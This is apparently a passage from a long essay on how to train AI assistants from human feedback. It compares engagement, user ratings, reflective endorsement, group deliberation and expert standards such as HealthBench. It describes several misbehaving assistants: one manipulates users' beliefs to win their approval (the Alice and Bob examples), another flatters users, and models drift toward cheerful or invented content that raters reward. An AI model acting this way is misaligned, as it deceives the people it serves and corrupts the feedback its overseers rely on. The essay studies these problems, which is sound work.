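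Their model splits a user of an online platform into an impulsive self and a considered self. Each item the user views is worth v on average to the considered self and takes time worth W. After each item, the considered self wants to continue with probability q, and once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. But each item also has a probability p of catching the impulsive self, which moves on to the next without asking whether it is time to leave. The session therefore has a stretch the user wants, followed by a stretch that runs on impulse, and the averages are

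items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The considered self stays away if the net value would be negative. The table gives an example with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Somewhat compulsive | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very compulsive | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As compulsive as users will bear | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
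| Not compulsive, but holds interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A user who views ten items may get a net value of 10 or of zero, and the platform can't tell which from the length of the session. If it makes content more compulsive, engagement rises until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when compulsiveness is the only thing a platform can vary, the setting with the most engagement leaves the user with zero net value, even if the platform wants only to make its users happy. Asking users whether they were glad of the session would distinguish the sessions they valued from those that gave them nothing.

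The model assumes that the considered self's preferences are the user's true ones, although economists dispute which of a person's conflicting choices shows what they truly want. It also assumes that the considered self can estimate what a visit is worth, which is reasonable for an evening of videos but doubtful for advice, where the user may reflect for a long time and still be wrong.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) is an audit of Twitter that compared what users say they want with what they do. In February 2023, the researchers collected the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm placed at the top of each of 806 users' feeds. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting whether the user would reply, share or linger. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each user followed,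 and asked the user whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent longer on the site with the algorithm. In the audit, users valued the tweets it chose only 0.06 standard deviations more than the latest tweets, and valued the political tweets it chose 0.18 less. Those political tweets were also 0.75 standard deviations angrier.

Milli and colleagues then rebuilt each feed from the ten tweets, out of about 20, that the user had said they most wanted. The new feeds contained less anger, less partisanship and less hostility between political sides. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common, so the feeds became more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, attacks on the other side became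 much rarer and users saw no extra content from their own side. No user had asked for that change, so it reflects the researchers' view of a good feed. The exercise was exploratory, and half of the small pool came from the engagement algorithm, so a platform with millions of tweets to choose from might do better.

Stated preferences are a better guide than engagement for tweets because readers can tell whether they want more of a tweet by reading it. Asking people did not avoid the problem in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, because they rated flattering responses more highly and were more inclined to return after receiving them.

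### Biases nobody has named

Every statistical repair starts with a list of faults, and that list can be incomplete without anyone noticing. Arena's original style control covered length and formatting. Arena later added emoji and emotional tone, after its analysts noticed that newer models had become more expressive. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Once the analysis controlled for these features, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. Until then, models had still benefited from an enthusiastic tone on the corrected leaderboard. Some of that benefit may have been deserved, since positive answers might also be better.

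Training makes an incomplete list of corrections more harmful. A model that can no longer raise its score by writing at length will drift towards whatever else pleases raters, such as cheerfulness, a confident manner or invented examples. The ratings will improve as this happens, so the developer needs a new set of checked answers to find the new fault.

Raters miss other errors even when they have every aid. Participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment sensibly trusted medical answers less than gardening ones, but among those who saw confidence indicators, the gap in perceived accuracy between right and wrong answers did not differ significantly by topic. Being wary of medical advice in general doesn't help anyone notice that a starting dose is five times too high. Asking users later works for the snake plant, but for the drug it means waiting until the patient has taken it.

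Family quarrels are difficult for a different reason. No document records whether the expectant parent was inconsiderate, so a confidence label would have nothing to measure. It might still help to ask users whether a reply considered how the sister-in-law felt, which they can tell by reading it. Replies that agree with the user are less likely to do this, so training on users' answers would reward more balanced replies without asking users to judge their own conduct. But someone first has to decide that a good reply considers the sister-in-law, and a user who came for reassurance may not agree.

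## The case for what users would endorse on reflection

A user who wants reassurance about a dispute with a sister-in-law may reject a balanced reply today but be glad of it a month later, after hearing the sister-in-law's side. Supporters of reflective endorsement would train the model on the user's later judgement, which is better informed and more considered, rather than on today's rating. This still leaves the judgement to the user. Some developers already appeal to this standard in their published principles, and philosophers developed versions of it long before AI assistants existed.

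### Wanting to want something else

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires. His unwilling addict craves the drug but doesn't want to be moved by the craving. Course notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt's remark that such an addict can meaningfully call the craving "a force other than his own". Frankfurt contrasted the addict with a "wanton", who may have the same conflicting desires but has no preference about which one he acts on. When someone gives a thumbs-up to a flattering reply but also wishes they were harder to flatter, the thumbs-up records only the first-order desire.

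A person who has the facts wrong can be mistaken about both kinds of desire. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what a fully informed version of them would want their actual self to want. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, groups these views as full information accounts and traces them to John Stuart Mill's test, which ranks two options by the preference of someone fully acquainted with both.

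Railton's wording matters when we judge advice. A fully informed version of the expectant parent would have no use for a reply explaining how the sister-in-law felt, because they would already know, but they might still want their uninformed self to read it.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied this idea to a future AI far more capable than people. He starts with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky proposes that the AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, had better judgement and had more of the character they wish they had, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes this as a goal only for an extremely advanced system whose makers are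 extremely confident that they can align it on complicated targets.

No developer can compute such a thing today, but Yudkowsky's account of its limits is useful on a smaller scale. He measures how far an imagined judgement lies from the person's present one. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, they would need extended education and argument, and at a long distance they would find the judgement incomprehensible. He advises people helping a friend to stop at short distances, and to accept the friend's view if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees. He also gives distant future selves more power to stop an action than to order one. A developer could likewise let predicted regret block a reply, such as a furious message drafted for the user to send, but require much better evidence before steering the user towards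 a particular choice.

### A flattered user's two ratings

Suppose the expectant parent scores replies by how they feel to read and what happens afterwards. The agreeing reply is worth 3 points in comfort. If the sister-in-law is badly hurt and nobody apologises, a lasting rift costs 10 points. The disapproving reply costs 1 point in discomfort, but it leads to an apology that prevents the rift. If p is the probability that she is badly hurt, then

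value of the agreeing reply = 3 − 10p

value of the disapproving reply = −1

and the parent should prefer the disapproving reply once p exceeds 0.4. At first they think the probability is 20%. After hearing from their brother that she cried for the rest of Christmas, they put it at 90%.

| Reply | Present value (p = 0.2) | Informed value (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | 1 | −6 |
| Disapproving | −1 | −1 |

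The parent gives the same weight to each thing in both columns. With these values as scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, the parent would choose the agreeing reply 88% of the time at present and less than 1% of the time when informed. A reward model trained on the present choices would teach the assistant to favor the reply that is worse by the parent's own standards.

Careful thought can change the ranking without new facts. If the parent decides that a reply's effect on their mood shouldn't count, then at the original 20% the agreeing reply is worth −2 and the disapproving one 0.

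On reflection, some users may still prefer the agreeing reply. Someone who has never been close to their brother might lose only 3 points from a rift. The agreeing reply is then worth 0.3 even at 90%, so this person still prefers it after learning everything. A therapist or Reddit users might disapprove, but on this view the assistant should respect the person's preference.

### Knowing what another life is like

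We can fairly easily imagine the parent with one more fact, but it is much harder to say what being fully informed would involve when the choice is between whole ways of life. In 1994 Sobel asked how one person could learn at first hand what each of their possible lives would be like. Part of living as an Amish person who has never considered any other life is knowing little about the alternatives, and someone who remembers a career in the city can't have that experience. They could perhaps forget the city, live the Amish life and then recover all their memories, but they would still have to compare the two lives from some standpoint, and each life may have taught them to rank the other lower.

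Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that this much information would also change the person who received it. People appreciate facts through their own temperament and concerns. Someone able to appreciate every possible life from the inside would have to be so different from the actual person that it is unclear why the actual person should accept their verdict.

Most requests to an assistant do not require anything like this. The parent needs to know only how one relative felt after one conversation, and will be recognisably the same person after finding out. Sobel's and Rosati's arguments apply more strongly to advice about joining a religion, leaving a marriage or having a first child. A developer can still try to correct particular mistakes in those cases, such as a false belief about custody law, without claiming to know which life the user would choose if they understood all the options.

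But learning more doesn't always bring a user's judgement closer to the one they would reach if fully informed. If the parent learns that the sister-in-law is angry before learning about the miscarriage, they may feel more wronged than they did at the start. Whoever chooses which facts to show therefore has a lot of influence over what the user endorses.

### Why an informed answer should count

David Enoch's 2005 paper *Why Idealize?* raised a different objection. People who want to know the time have good reason to check that their watch has a charged battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and a new battery would improve nothing. Similarly, Enoch argued, it makes sense to prefer informed desires if they are better at detecting what is good for someone. But if a person's desires make things good for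 them, as Brandt and Railton held, Enoch asked why we shouldn't use the desires the person actually has.

Sobel answered with an analogy to an ice cream tasting. A careful tester cleanses people's palates between flavours, makes sure they are equally hungry and varies the order. The tester can do this without believing that some flavour is the right one to like. The precautions give people an accurate idea of what they are choosing between, so that their preference doesn't depend on, say, the toothpaste they used beforehand. Sobel thinks information about a life serves the same purpose. He adds that anyone trying to rig the procedure to produce a favoured answer would choose one with more predictable results.

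Enoch had already conceded that his argument is weaker against philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value, and Sobel counts Brandt and Railton among them. Enoch and Sobel continued to disagree, and Enoch replied again in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's answer seems good enough for questions of taste, and perhaps for the quarrel, where much depends on how the parent weighs comfort against family. Enoch's watch comparison fits a dose of labetalol better. The right dose doesn't depend on what an informed patient would approve of, so the patient's reflective rating is only evidence of what the right dose is, and a pharmacist's judgment may be better evidence. The case for reflective endorsement is therefore strongest where a good answer depends on what the user cares about.

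### Talking before fitting a reward model

Developers can't consult a fully informed user, so they have to settle for one who has thought a little more than usual. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tested a system called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, which asks people to explain and reconsider their values before it judges anything on their behalf. An earlier version, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), explains the steps with a simulated orchard. Four agents each own a quarter of a small grid, and one earns rewards by picking apples. The user wants that agent to be "respectful".

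The system sorts more than 1,000 recordings of the agent's behaviour into clusters of similar recordings and shows the user the most typical one from each. The user says in a few sentences whether the agent was respectful and why. A language model then guesses which features the user cares about, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and suggests others, such as whether it picks up litter. The user accepts or rejects these suggestions and can go back to reassess the recordings.

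Next, the language model estimates the probability that the user would call each recording in a second pool respectful (p₁) or disrespectful (p₀). It measures its uncertainty as

U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|

so that a 90–10 split gives 0.2 and a 55–45 split gives 0.9. It asks the user about the most uncertain recording, adds the answer to the conversation and repeats. In the end, the language model serves as the user's personal reward model, reading the whole conversation before it judges new behaviour.

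Blair and colleagues tried this on the orchard with 21 people at the University of Waterloo. Nine people worked on dilemmas about whom a driverless car should endanger. To save time, the researchers allowed only one round of each stage. The conversations averaged about 16 minutes for the orchard and 18 for the car dilemmas. Participants then labelled 50 cases, and the researchers checked how well each method predicted labels it had not been given. The orchard scores give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing scores 50%.

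| Method | Orchard | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Explained examples without reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 labels from every participant | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue helped most where people disagreed about what the value meant. In the orchard, participants used 12 different features to judge respect, and a network trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance. Participants agreed more about the car, and simple networks with 30 labels per person easily beat the dialogue, which used only six examples. The language model was GPT-3.5, so a current model might do considerably better.

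It is less clear that reflection improved anyone's judgement. The score measures how well the system predicts what people say after the conversation, so it can't show whether they were wiser by then. The reflective dialogue also gave the language model more text to learn from, which could have raised its accuracy even if nobody changed their mind. Blair and colleagues report that the method also helped people with fixed opinions, which suggests at least part of the gain came from better communication. Only seven of the 21 orchard participants, and one of the nine in the other study, went back to reassess their first examples.

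In interviews, some participants said their idea of respect had grown more nuanced. Several had revised it because the system suggested a feature they hadn't considered. The same language model that made the suggestions would later act as the judge, which is a concern even if a suggestion about litter seems harmless.

### Asking again after a few days

A simpler method is to ask for the rating again. The developer saves the two replies about Christmas, waits until the user has had time to learn more, and shows the user both replies again in random order, with any facts that have come to light. The user then says which reply they would rather have received. This method would miss users who had come to believe something false and still approved of the advice, as some of the Claude users studied by Sharma and colleagues did. It also assumes that users who change their answer have changed their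 mind.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. The researchers asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features and the patients in a new order each time. The analysis covered the 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

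When people were shown the same pair repeatedly, they departed from their own most common answer 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the pair involved difficult trade-offs. If these departures are random and independent, two answers from the same person will differ about 11% of the time at the lower rate and 32% at the higher one, even though the person's view hasn't changed. A developer who gives users new information and asks them about hard cases again therefore needs a comparison group that rates the same replies again without the information. If 40% of informed users and 32% of the comparison group switch, only eight percentage points of the switching can be due to the information.

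Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session to see whether the person's way of deciding had changed. Each person's models agreed slightly less the longer the time between sessions (a correlation of −0.12). They then split people at the median by how stable their answers were and, separately, by how stable their models were.

| Answers | Models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
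|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on the feature they found most important |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but began by using more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept weighing many features in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features but changed how much each one counted |

People who came to rely on one feature may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired and taken a shortcut. A developer would want to train on their later answers in the first case and their earlier ones in the second, but the choices alone don't show which case it is. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to collect people's reasons.

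When the researchers trained a separate preference model for each person, the error rate averaged 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for people who were stable on both. The models' errors for the unstable group also tended to increase with time since training.

Nobody gave participants new facts or asked them to reconsider, so the study does not show that people's reflective judgements are unstable. But people who took longer over the repeated pairs were slightly less consistent, even after the researchers allowed for each pair's difficulty, which counts against assuming that more thought always settles a question. Kidney allocation was also hypothetical for these participants, and they might hold firmer views about their own families.

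### Deliberating in a group

In deliberative polling, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed, people reflect on an issue as a group. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give the participants balanced briefing papers, and bring them together to discuss the issue in small groups and question experts from opposing sides. They then repeat the survey. The final answers are meant to show what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider the issue properly. Blair and colleagues cite this work among the evidence that people form more considered preferences when they examine their values and reasoning.

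A developer could ask such a group whether an assistant should mention an absent relative's side of a quarrel, then use its answer as a rule for training. Consulting a group would be far too expensive for individual replies, but a few hundred carefully considered cases could show where millions of quick ratings tend to go wrong. The discussions would also give people arguments from someone other than the assistant.

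However, the group can't tell what a particular user would endorse. Its members don't know whether the expectant parent and the brother were ever close, and they might impose a rule that suits most families on one it doesn't fit. Participants may also move towards the most confident speaker's view. Deliberation is therefore better suited to choosing general rules, which users can depart from, than to estimating what one person would endorse on reflection.

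### When the assistant shapes the reflection

All these methods ask a person to judge an assistant that may already have changed how they think. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that calming her worries about health achieves this better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and sincerely approves of how things went, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

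Standard models of reinforcement learning use a single, fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the reward depend on the person's "cognitive state", which includes their beliefs, preferences and emotions, and let the assistant's actions change that state. The value of an action can then depend on which version of the person judges it.

In the main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, which will turn him into a believer. Bob currently values each exposure at −100. Once he believes them, he will value each at +100, including the one that converted him. The scores for three exposures are as follows.

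| Whose judgement counts | Total score |
|---|---|
| Bob before the first exposure | −300 |
| Bob at the time of each exposure | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
| Bob afterwards | +300 |

Converting Bob brings the assistant a net gain in approval from the third exposure if he gives his approval as he goes along, but immediately if he gives it at the end. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to the second case, because raters judge a reply after it may have persuaded them. A delayed rating has the same weakness and gives the assistant more time to influence the user.

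Using Bob's original judgement would protect him here, but it would also prevent people from learning. If Bob had started as a believer, the assistant would have kept him one, and would have pulled him back if he began to doubt. The developer could instead choose one version of Bob as the authority, and Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition as an approach of this kind. Someone then has to decide which version deserves that authority. They can't decide from the scores, because a course of therapy that Bob dreads beforehand and values afterwards could produce the same table.

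Choosing an authority may not even preserve the preferences the developer chose. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one won't make him happy. If the ambitious Derek is the authority, the assistant should encourage him to write, and should keep encouraging him after he becomes a poet and hates it.

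Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found none that avoided both harmful influence and excessive caution. The most cautious one lets an assistant act only if every version of the person it could bring about would consider the result at least as good as if it had done nothing. In Bob's case, the assistant can only do nothing. The examples are deliberately simple and show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. Because they assume that the developer already knows exactly what every version of the person wants, better measurement would not remove the problem.

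Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that assistants will change what people want and try to set limits on how. They ask an assistant to improve a person's well-being subject to five constraints:

- The person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values should not come into lasting conflict.
- At the end of a chosen period, the person should not wish that things had gone differently in some way that was readily available.
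- The person's preferences should stay within a set distance of where they would have been under some baseline, both at each step and in total.
- The assistant should not increase factual errors in beliefs that affect the person's preferences.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, the assistant should keep their options open.

The second constraint is reflective endorsement. On its own, it has the weakness that Carroll and colleagues identified, because the assistant has already influenced the person who gives the endorsement at the end of the period. Bob would pass this test after his conversion because he would now endorse his new beliefs. The limits on influence and factual error are meant to rule out cases like his, and they would if the theories are false and he would not have come across them otherwise.

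The limit on influence works less well for the Christmas quarrel. Suppose that without an assistant, the parent's chance of choosing to apologise would be 50%, 55% and 60% over three weeks, and a flattering assistant lowers it to 45%, 40% and 30%. The gaps are 5, 15 and 30 points, or 50 in total. A limit of 20 points at any time and 40 overall would forbid this. But an assistant that encouraged the parent to ask the sister-in-law how she felt might raise the chance to 55%, 70% and 90%. Those gaps are the same size, so the limits would forbid that too.

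Kanwal and Tran allow a different baseline when doing nothing is the wrong comparison, and suggest a human tutor as the baseline for an educational assistant. If the baseline here were a tactful friend who would have raised the parent's chance of apologising to 55%, 70% and 85%, the helpful assistant would pass easily and the flattering one would fail by a wide margin. The choice of baseline then largely determines the result, and someone who chooses a tactful friend has already decided what good advice looks like. Kanwal and Tran are open about this, and leave the baseline, the limits and the way of measuring preferences for others to settle. They present no experiment.

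A developer can still reduce the assistant's control over users' reflection by keeping it out of the process. One group of users could reconsider their ratings after talking to the assistant, another after talking to a different model, and a third after reading an account from the other person in the quarrel. If only the first group still prefers the assistant's original reply, that preference is probably due in part to the assistant's persuasion. Agreement between the groups would be more reassuring, but different models may have learned the same habits from similar ratings. Someone who has discussed their family with an assistant for months will also bring its portrayal of the sister-in-law to any conversation about her.

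## The case for expert judgement and professional standards

Defenders of expert judgement argue that when users can't see an error, people who can see it should decide what training rewards. Users in Warren and colleagues' experiment could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, but a pharmacist would probably notice at once that the suggested starting dose of labetalol was five times too high. A pharmacist can also judge an answer about a drug without having talked to the assistant, and defenders add that experts have less reason to enjoy flattery aimed at someone else.

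The argument holds only if experts notice what users miss and are also right. The evidence that they notice what users miss is better than the evidence that they are right.

### Errors that untrained raters miss

An assertive tone can hide factual errors from ordinary raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several models of the time write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For some answers, the models were given a hidden instruction to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google and mark factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller set themselves. The table excludes refusals.

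| Tone | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Unchanged | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the most errors in cautious answers and the fewest in assertive ones, while the researchers' checks found the opposite. A developer who trained a model to avoid reported errors would therefore have made it more assertive and possibly less accurate. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so chance could explain why they found more errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, but it can't easily explain why crowdworkers found so few of the real errors. Overall quality ratings were no better as a guide to accuracy. They had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive an answer sounded, and a factual error lowered them far less than a refusal did.

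Hosking and colleagues were not specialists in the subjects of these answers, and they knew what they were testing. They differed from the crowdworkers, who earned 60 pence for checking a pair of answers, mainly in taking more care. A developer may therefore be able to get some of the benefit that people attribute to expertise by paying raters to spend longer.

Professional training seems to matter more when recognising a fault requires interpretation. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice. The model answered each post in three ways: with no special instruction, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. Two raters with clinical training and 94 untrained adults then checked a sample of the replies for particular behaviours, including endorsement, which covers agreeing with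 the user's account of events or their judgement of other people.

Friend-style replies contained more endorsement and fewer alternative interpretations than therapist-style ones, but the untrained raters found the two about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). By majority vote, they identified only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had marked, even though the form asked about each kind of behaviour directly. With so few instances, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42 to 75%. The trained raters also agreed with each other least about endorsement, scoring 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.80 for comforting behaviour. The 30 instances exclude those the trained raters disagreed about, where an untrained rater's answer may have been as defensible as either of theirs.

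Untrained raters also score more generously than experts. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers gave higher average scores on 18 of 21 components of empathy.

Lay and expert ratings can seem to measure different things. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) reports that one AI judge's scores for a set of summaries correlated at 0.55 with experts' ratings and 0.04 with crowdworkers'. The experts' ratings distinguished between the systems that wrote the summaries, which is what a developer needs, while the crowdworkers' ratings varied mainly with the article being summarized.

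*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) gives an agreement of −0.35 between crowdworkers and experts on whether summaries were consistent with their source. This doesn't necessarily mean the two groups ranked the summaries in opposite orders, because a steady difference in how high they score can also make this measure negative. The crowdworkers' most common score was 4 on every criterion, while the experts gave high scores for consistency.

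A developer also has to identify the experts, and testing candidates on cases with known answers is safer than asking about their qualifications. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" in a text meant one person or several. Crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English scored 68.5%, other crowdworkers 69.0%, and a group of local students with a background in English 80.8%.

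### Turning physicians' judgement into a score

OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how models handle conversations about health, in May 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), the company developed its 5,000 conversations with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote criteria describing what an answer should include or avoid, and gave each one a weight between −10 and +10. A grading model, GPT-4.1, reads an answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. The score is

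score = points from all criteria met / total positive points available

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example from their own company's medical assistant. A user writes that a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding into a joint after treatment with clotting factor and has falling blood pressure. The assistant recommends fluids and more clotting factor, but gives no dose and doesn't tell the user to call for help. The last two columns show invented variations on that answer. The points for criteria met include any negative points.

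| Criterion | Weight | Actual answer | With doses added | With a call for help first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first two sentences | +10 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Mentions fluids | +7 | +7 | +7 | +7 |
| Gives specific doses of clotting factor | +8 | 0 | +8 | 0 |
| Total, out of a possible 25 | | −3 | 5 | 17 |
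| Score (negative totals become 0) | | 0 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

A worried user might prefer the version with doses because it answers the question in more detail. The version that opens by telling the user to get help scores higher under the physicians' weights. Anyone who disagrees can see which weight to dispute, whereas a thumbs-up doesn't record why the user preferred an answer.

HealthBench is a test, but a developer could also use the grader's scores as the training reward. The developer would do better to keep the negative totals, since otherwise an answer with one dangerous omission would earn the same reward as an answer with three. Physicians would have to write the criteria only once, and the grader could then apply them to any number of answers.

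Criteria of this kind can favour longer answers, as ordinary votes can. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's criteria to the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, with a median of 12 criteria for each summary. About 70% of the criteria described content to include, so a longer answer had more chances to earn points. For this reason, LLMReference's *HealthBench* page ranks models by length-adjusted scores where it can.

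Models have improved on HealthBench but still have room to improve. OpenAI earlier reported scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for its later model o3. Both scored about 90% on a set of criteria that at least two physicians had validated, so most of the remaining difficulty was in other criteria. On HealthBench Professional, a related test whose results aren't directly comparable with these, Vellum lists length-adjusted scores of 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 60.9% for Claude Fable 5. Averages can hide poor individual answers, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that worst-case performance on the original test was a third lower.

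### How much physicians agree

OpenAI compared the grader's verdicts with those of physicians who had judged whether answers met 34 shared criteria. It measured agreement with macro F1, which averages two F1 scores, one for "met" verdicts and one for "not met", so a grader can't do well by calling almost everything "met". Each F1 score combines the share of the grader's verdicts that physicians agreed with and the share of the physicians' verdicts that the grader matched. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme of the conversation. The grader therefore agrees with physicians about as well as another physician would.

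Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Usually only two physicians judged each case. They answered "met" 77% of the time, and two people guessing independently at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases, so the physicians' agreement was modestly better than chance. Differences in how strict individual physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and most of the rest was specific to the case.

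Missing information caused some of the disagreement. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out context or used ambiguous wording, compared with 13.4% where the information was complete but the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Clearer, more complete conversations should therefore reduce disagreement, although these differences in uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation. Individual physicians may also be inconsistent, but HealthBench can't measure this because none of them judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined borderline breast biopsies and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

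Random disagreement among experts does less damage to training than a shared bias. Choosing the answers experts rate highest still improves quality as long as better answers tend to get higher ratings, and adding more experts reduces the random error.

### Standards for an assistant's role

Someone can reject user ratings without putting experts in charge. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. For instance, a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant.

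They first argue that "the user's preferences" often fails to pick out one way to behave, because what people want changes over time, depends on the situation and partly reflects what others around them want. They also point out that raters in RLHF seldom report what they want for themselves. Developers ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, which means judging it against a standard. On this view, the ratings are evidence of how well an answer meets the standard, so a developer who finds that they are bad evidence can discard them and keep the standard as the target.

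Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant would admit uncertainty about what a person values and, when the options are hard to compare, help them make an informed choice without claiming to know which is best. It would also put their lasting values ahead of some of their immediate requests, and respect other people. Both replies about Christmas may fall short of this. The agreeing reply gives too little weight to the sister-in-law, and the disapproving one passes judgement after hearing only one side.

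A negotiated standard differs from expert judgement because it gets its authority from agreement. A physician who says that 500 mg of labetalol is too much for a first dose is reporting a fact that negotiation can't change. Whether an assistant should bring up an absent relative's feelings unasked is a different kind of question. Therapists can describe the likely effects, but users and their relatives also have a claim to help decide, although they have no special training. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a model that can write copyrighted stories. Most users might say they would enjoy it, but the copyright owners could have a veto because the work is theirs, whatever they know about law or AI.

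They also argue that this approach is practical. People who disagree about what makes a good life may still accept common rules for an assistant, much as they accept traffic laws. A model can learn a limited set of rules more easily than it can work out and balance everyone's preferences. Negotiating every rule with everyone would still be impossible. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) starts from a similar view and proposes approximating the agreement people would reach, using methods that require fewer resources.

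The proposal says little about who can tell whether an answer meets the standard. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had a clear standard of factual accuracy and instructions for checking it, but they still missed most of the errors in assertive answers. A standard of truthfulness therefore needs skilled or careful people to apply it. People can also accept a broad standard such as "respects the values of others" while disagreeing about what it requires at Christmas. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a research programme but report no experiment, so it is unknown how often negotiation would produce rules precise enough to train on.

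### When experts are likely to be right

Experts can agree with each other and still be wrong. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had documented errors in human judgement, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied how experienced fire commanders make good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation has to contain regular signs of what will happen, and the expert needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn them. They also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is sound.

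The pharmacist passes easily because the dose of labetalol doesn't depend on intuition. Researchers gave the drug to patients and recorded what happened, and the pharmacist can look up the result. Published standards like this let experts use feedback they never received themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a suggestion that tests based on physicians' opinions may produce more disagreement than tests based on clinical guidelines.

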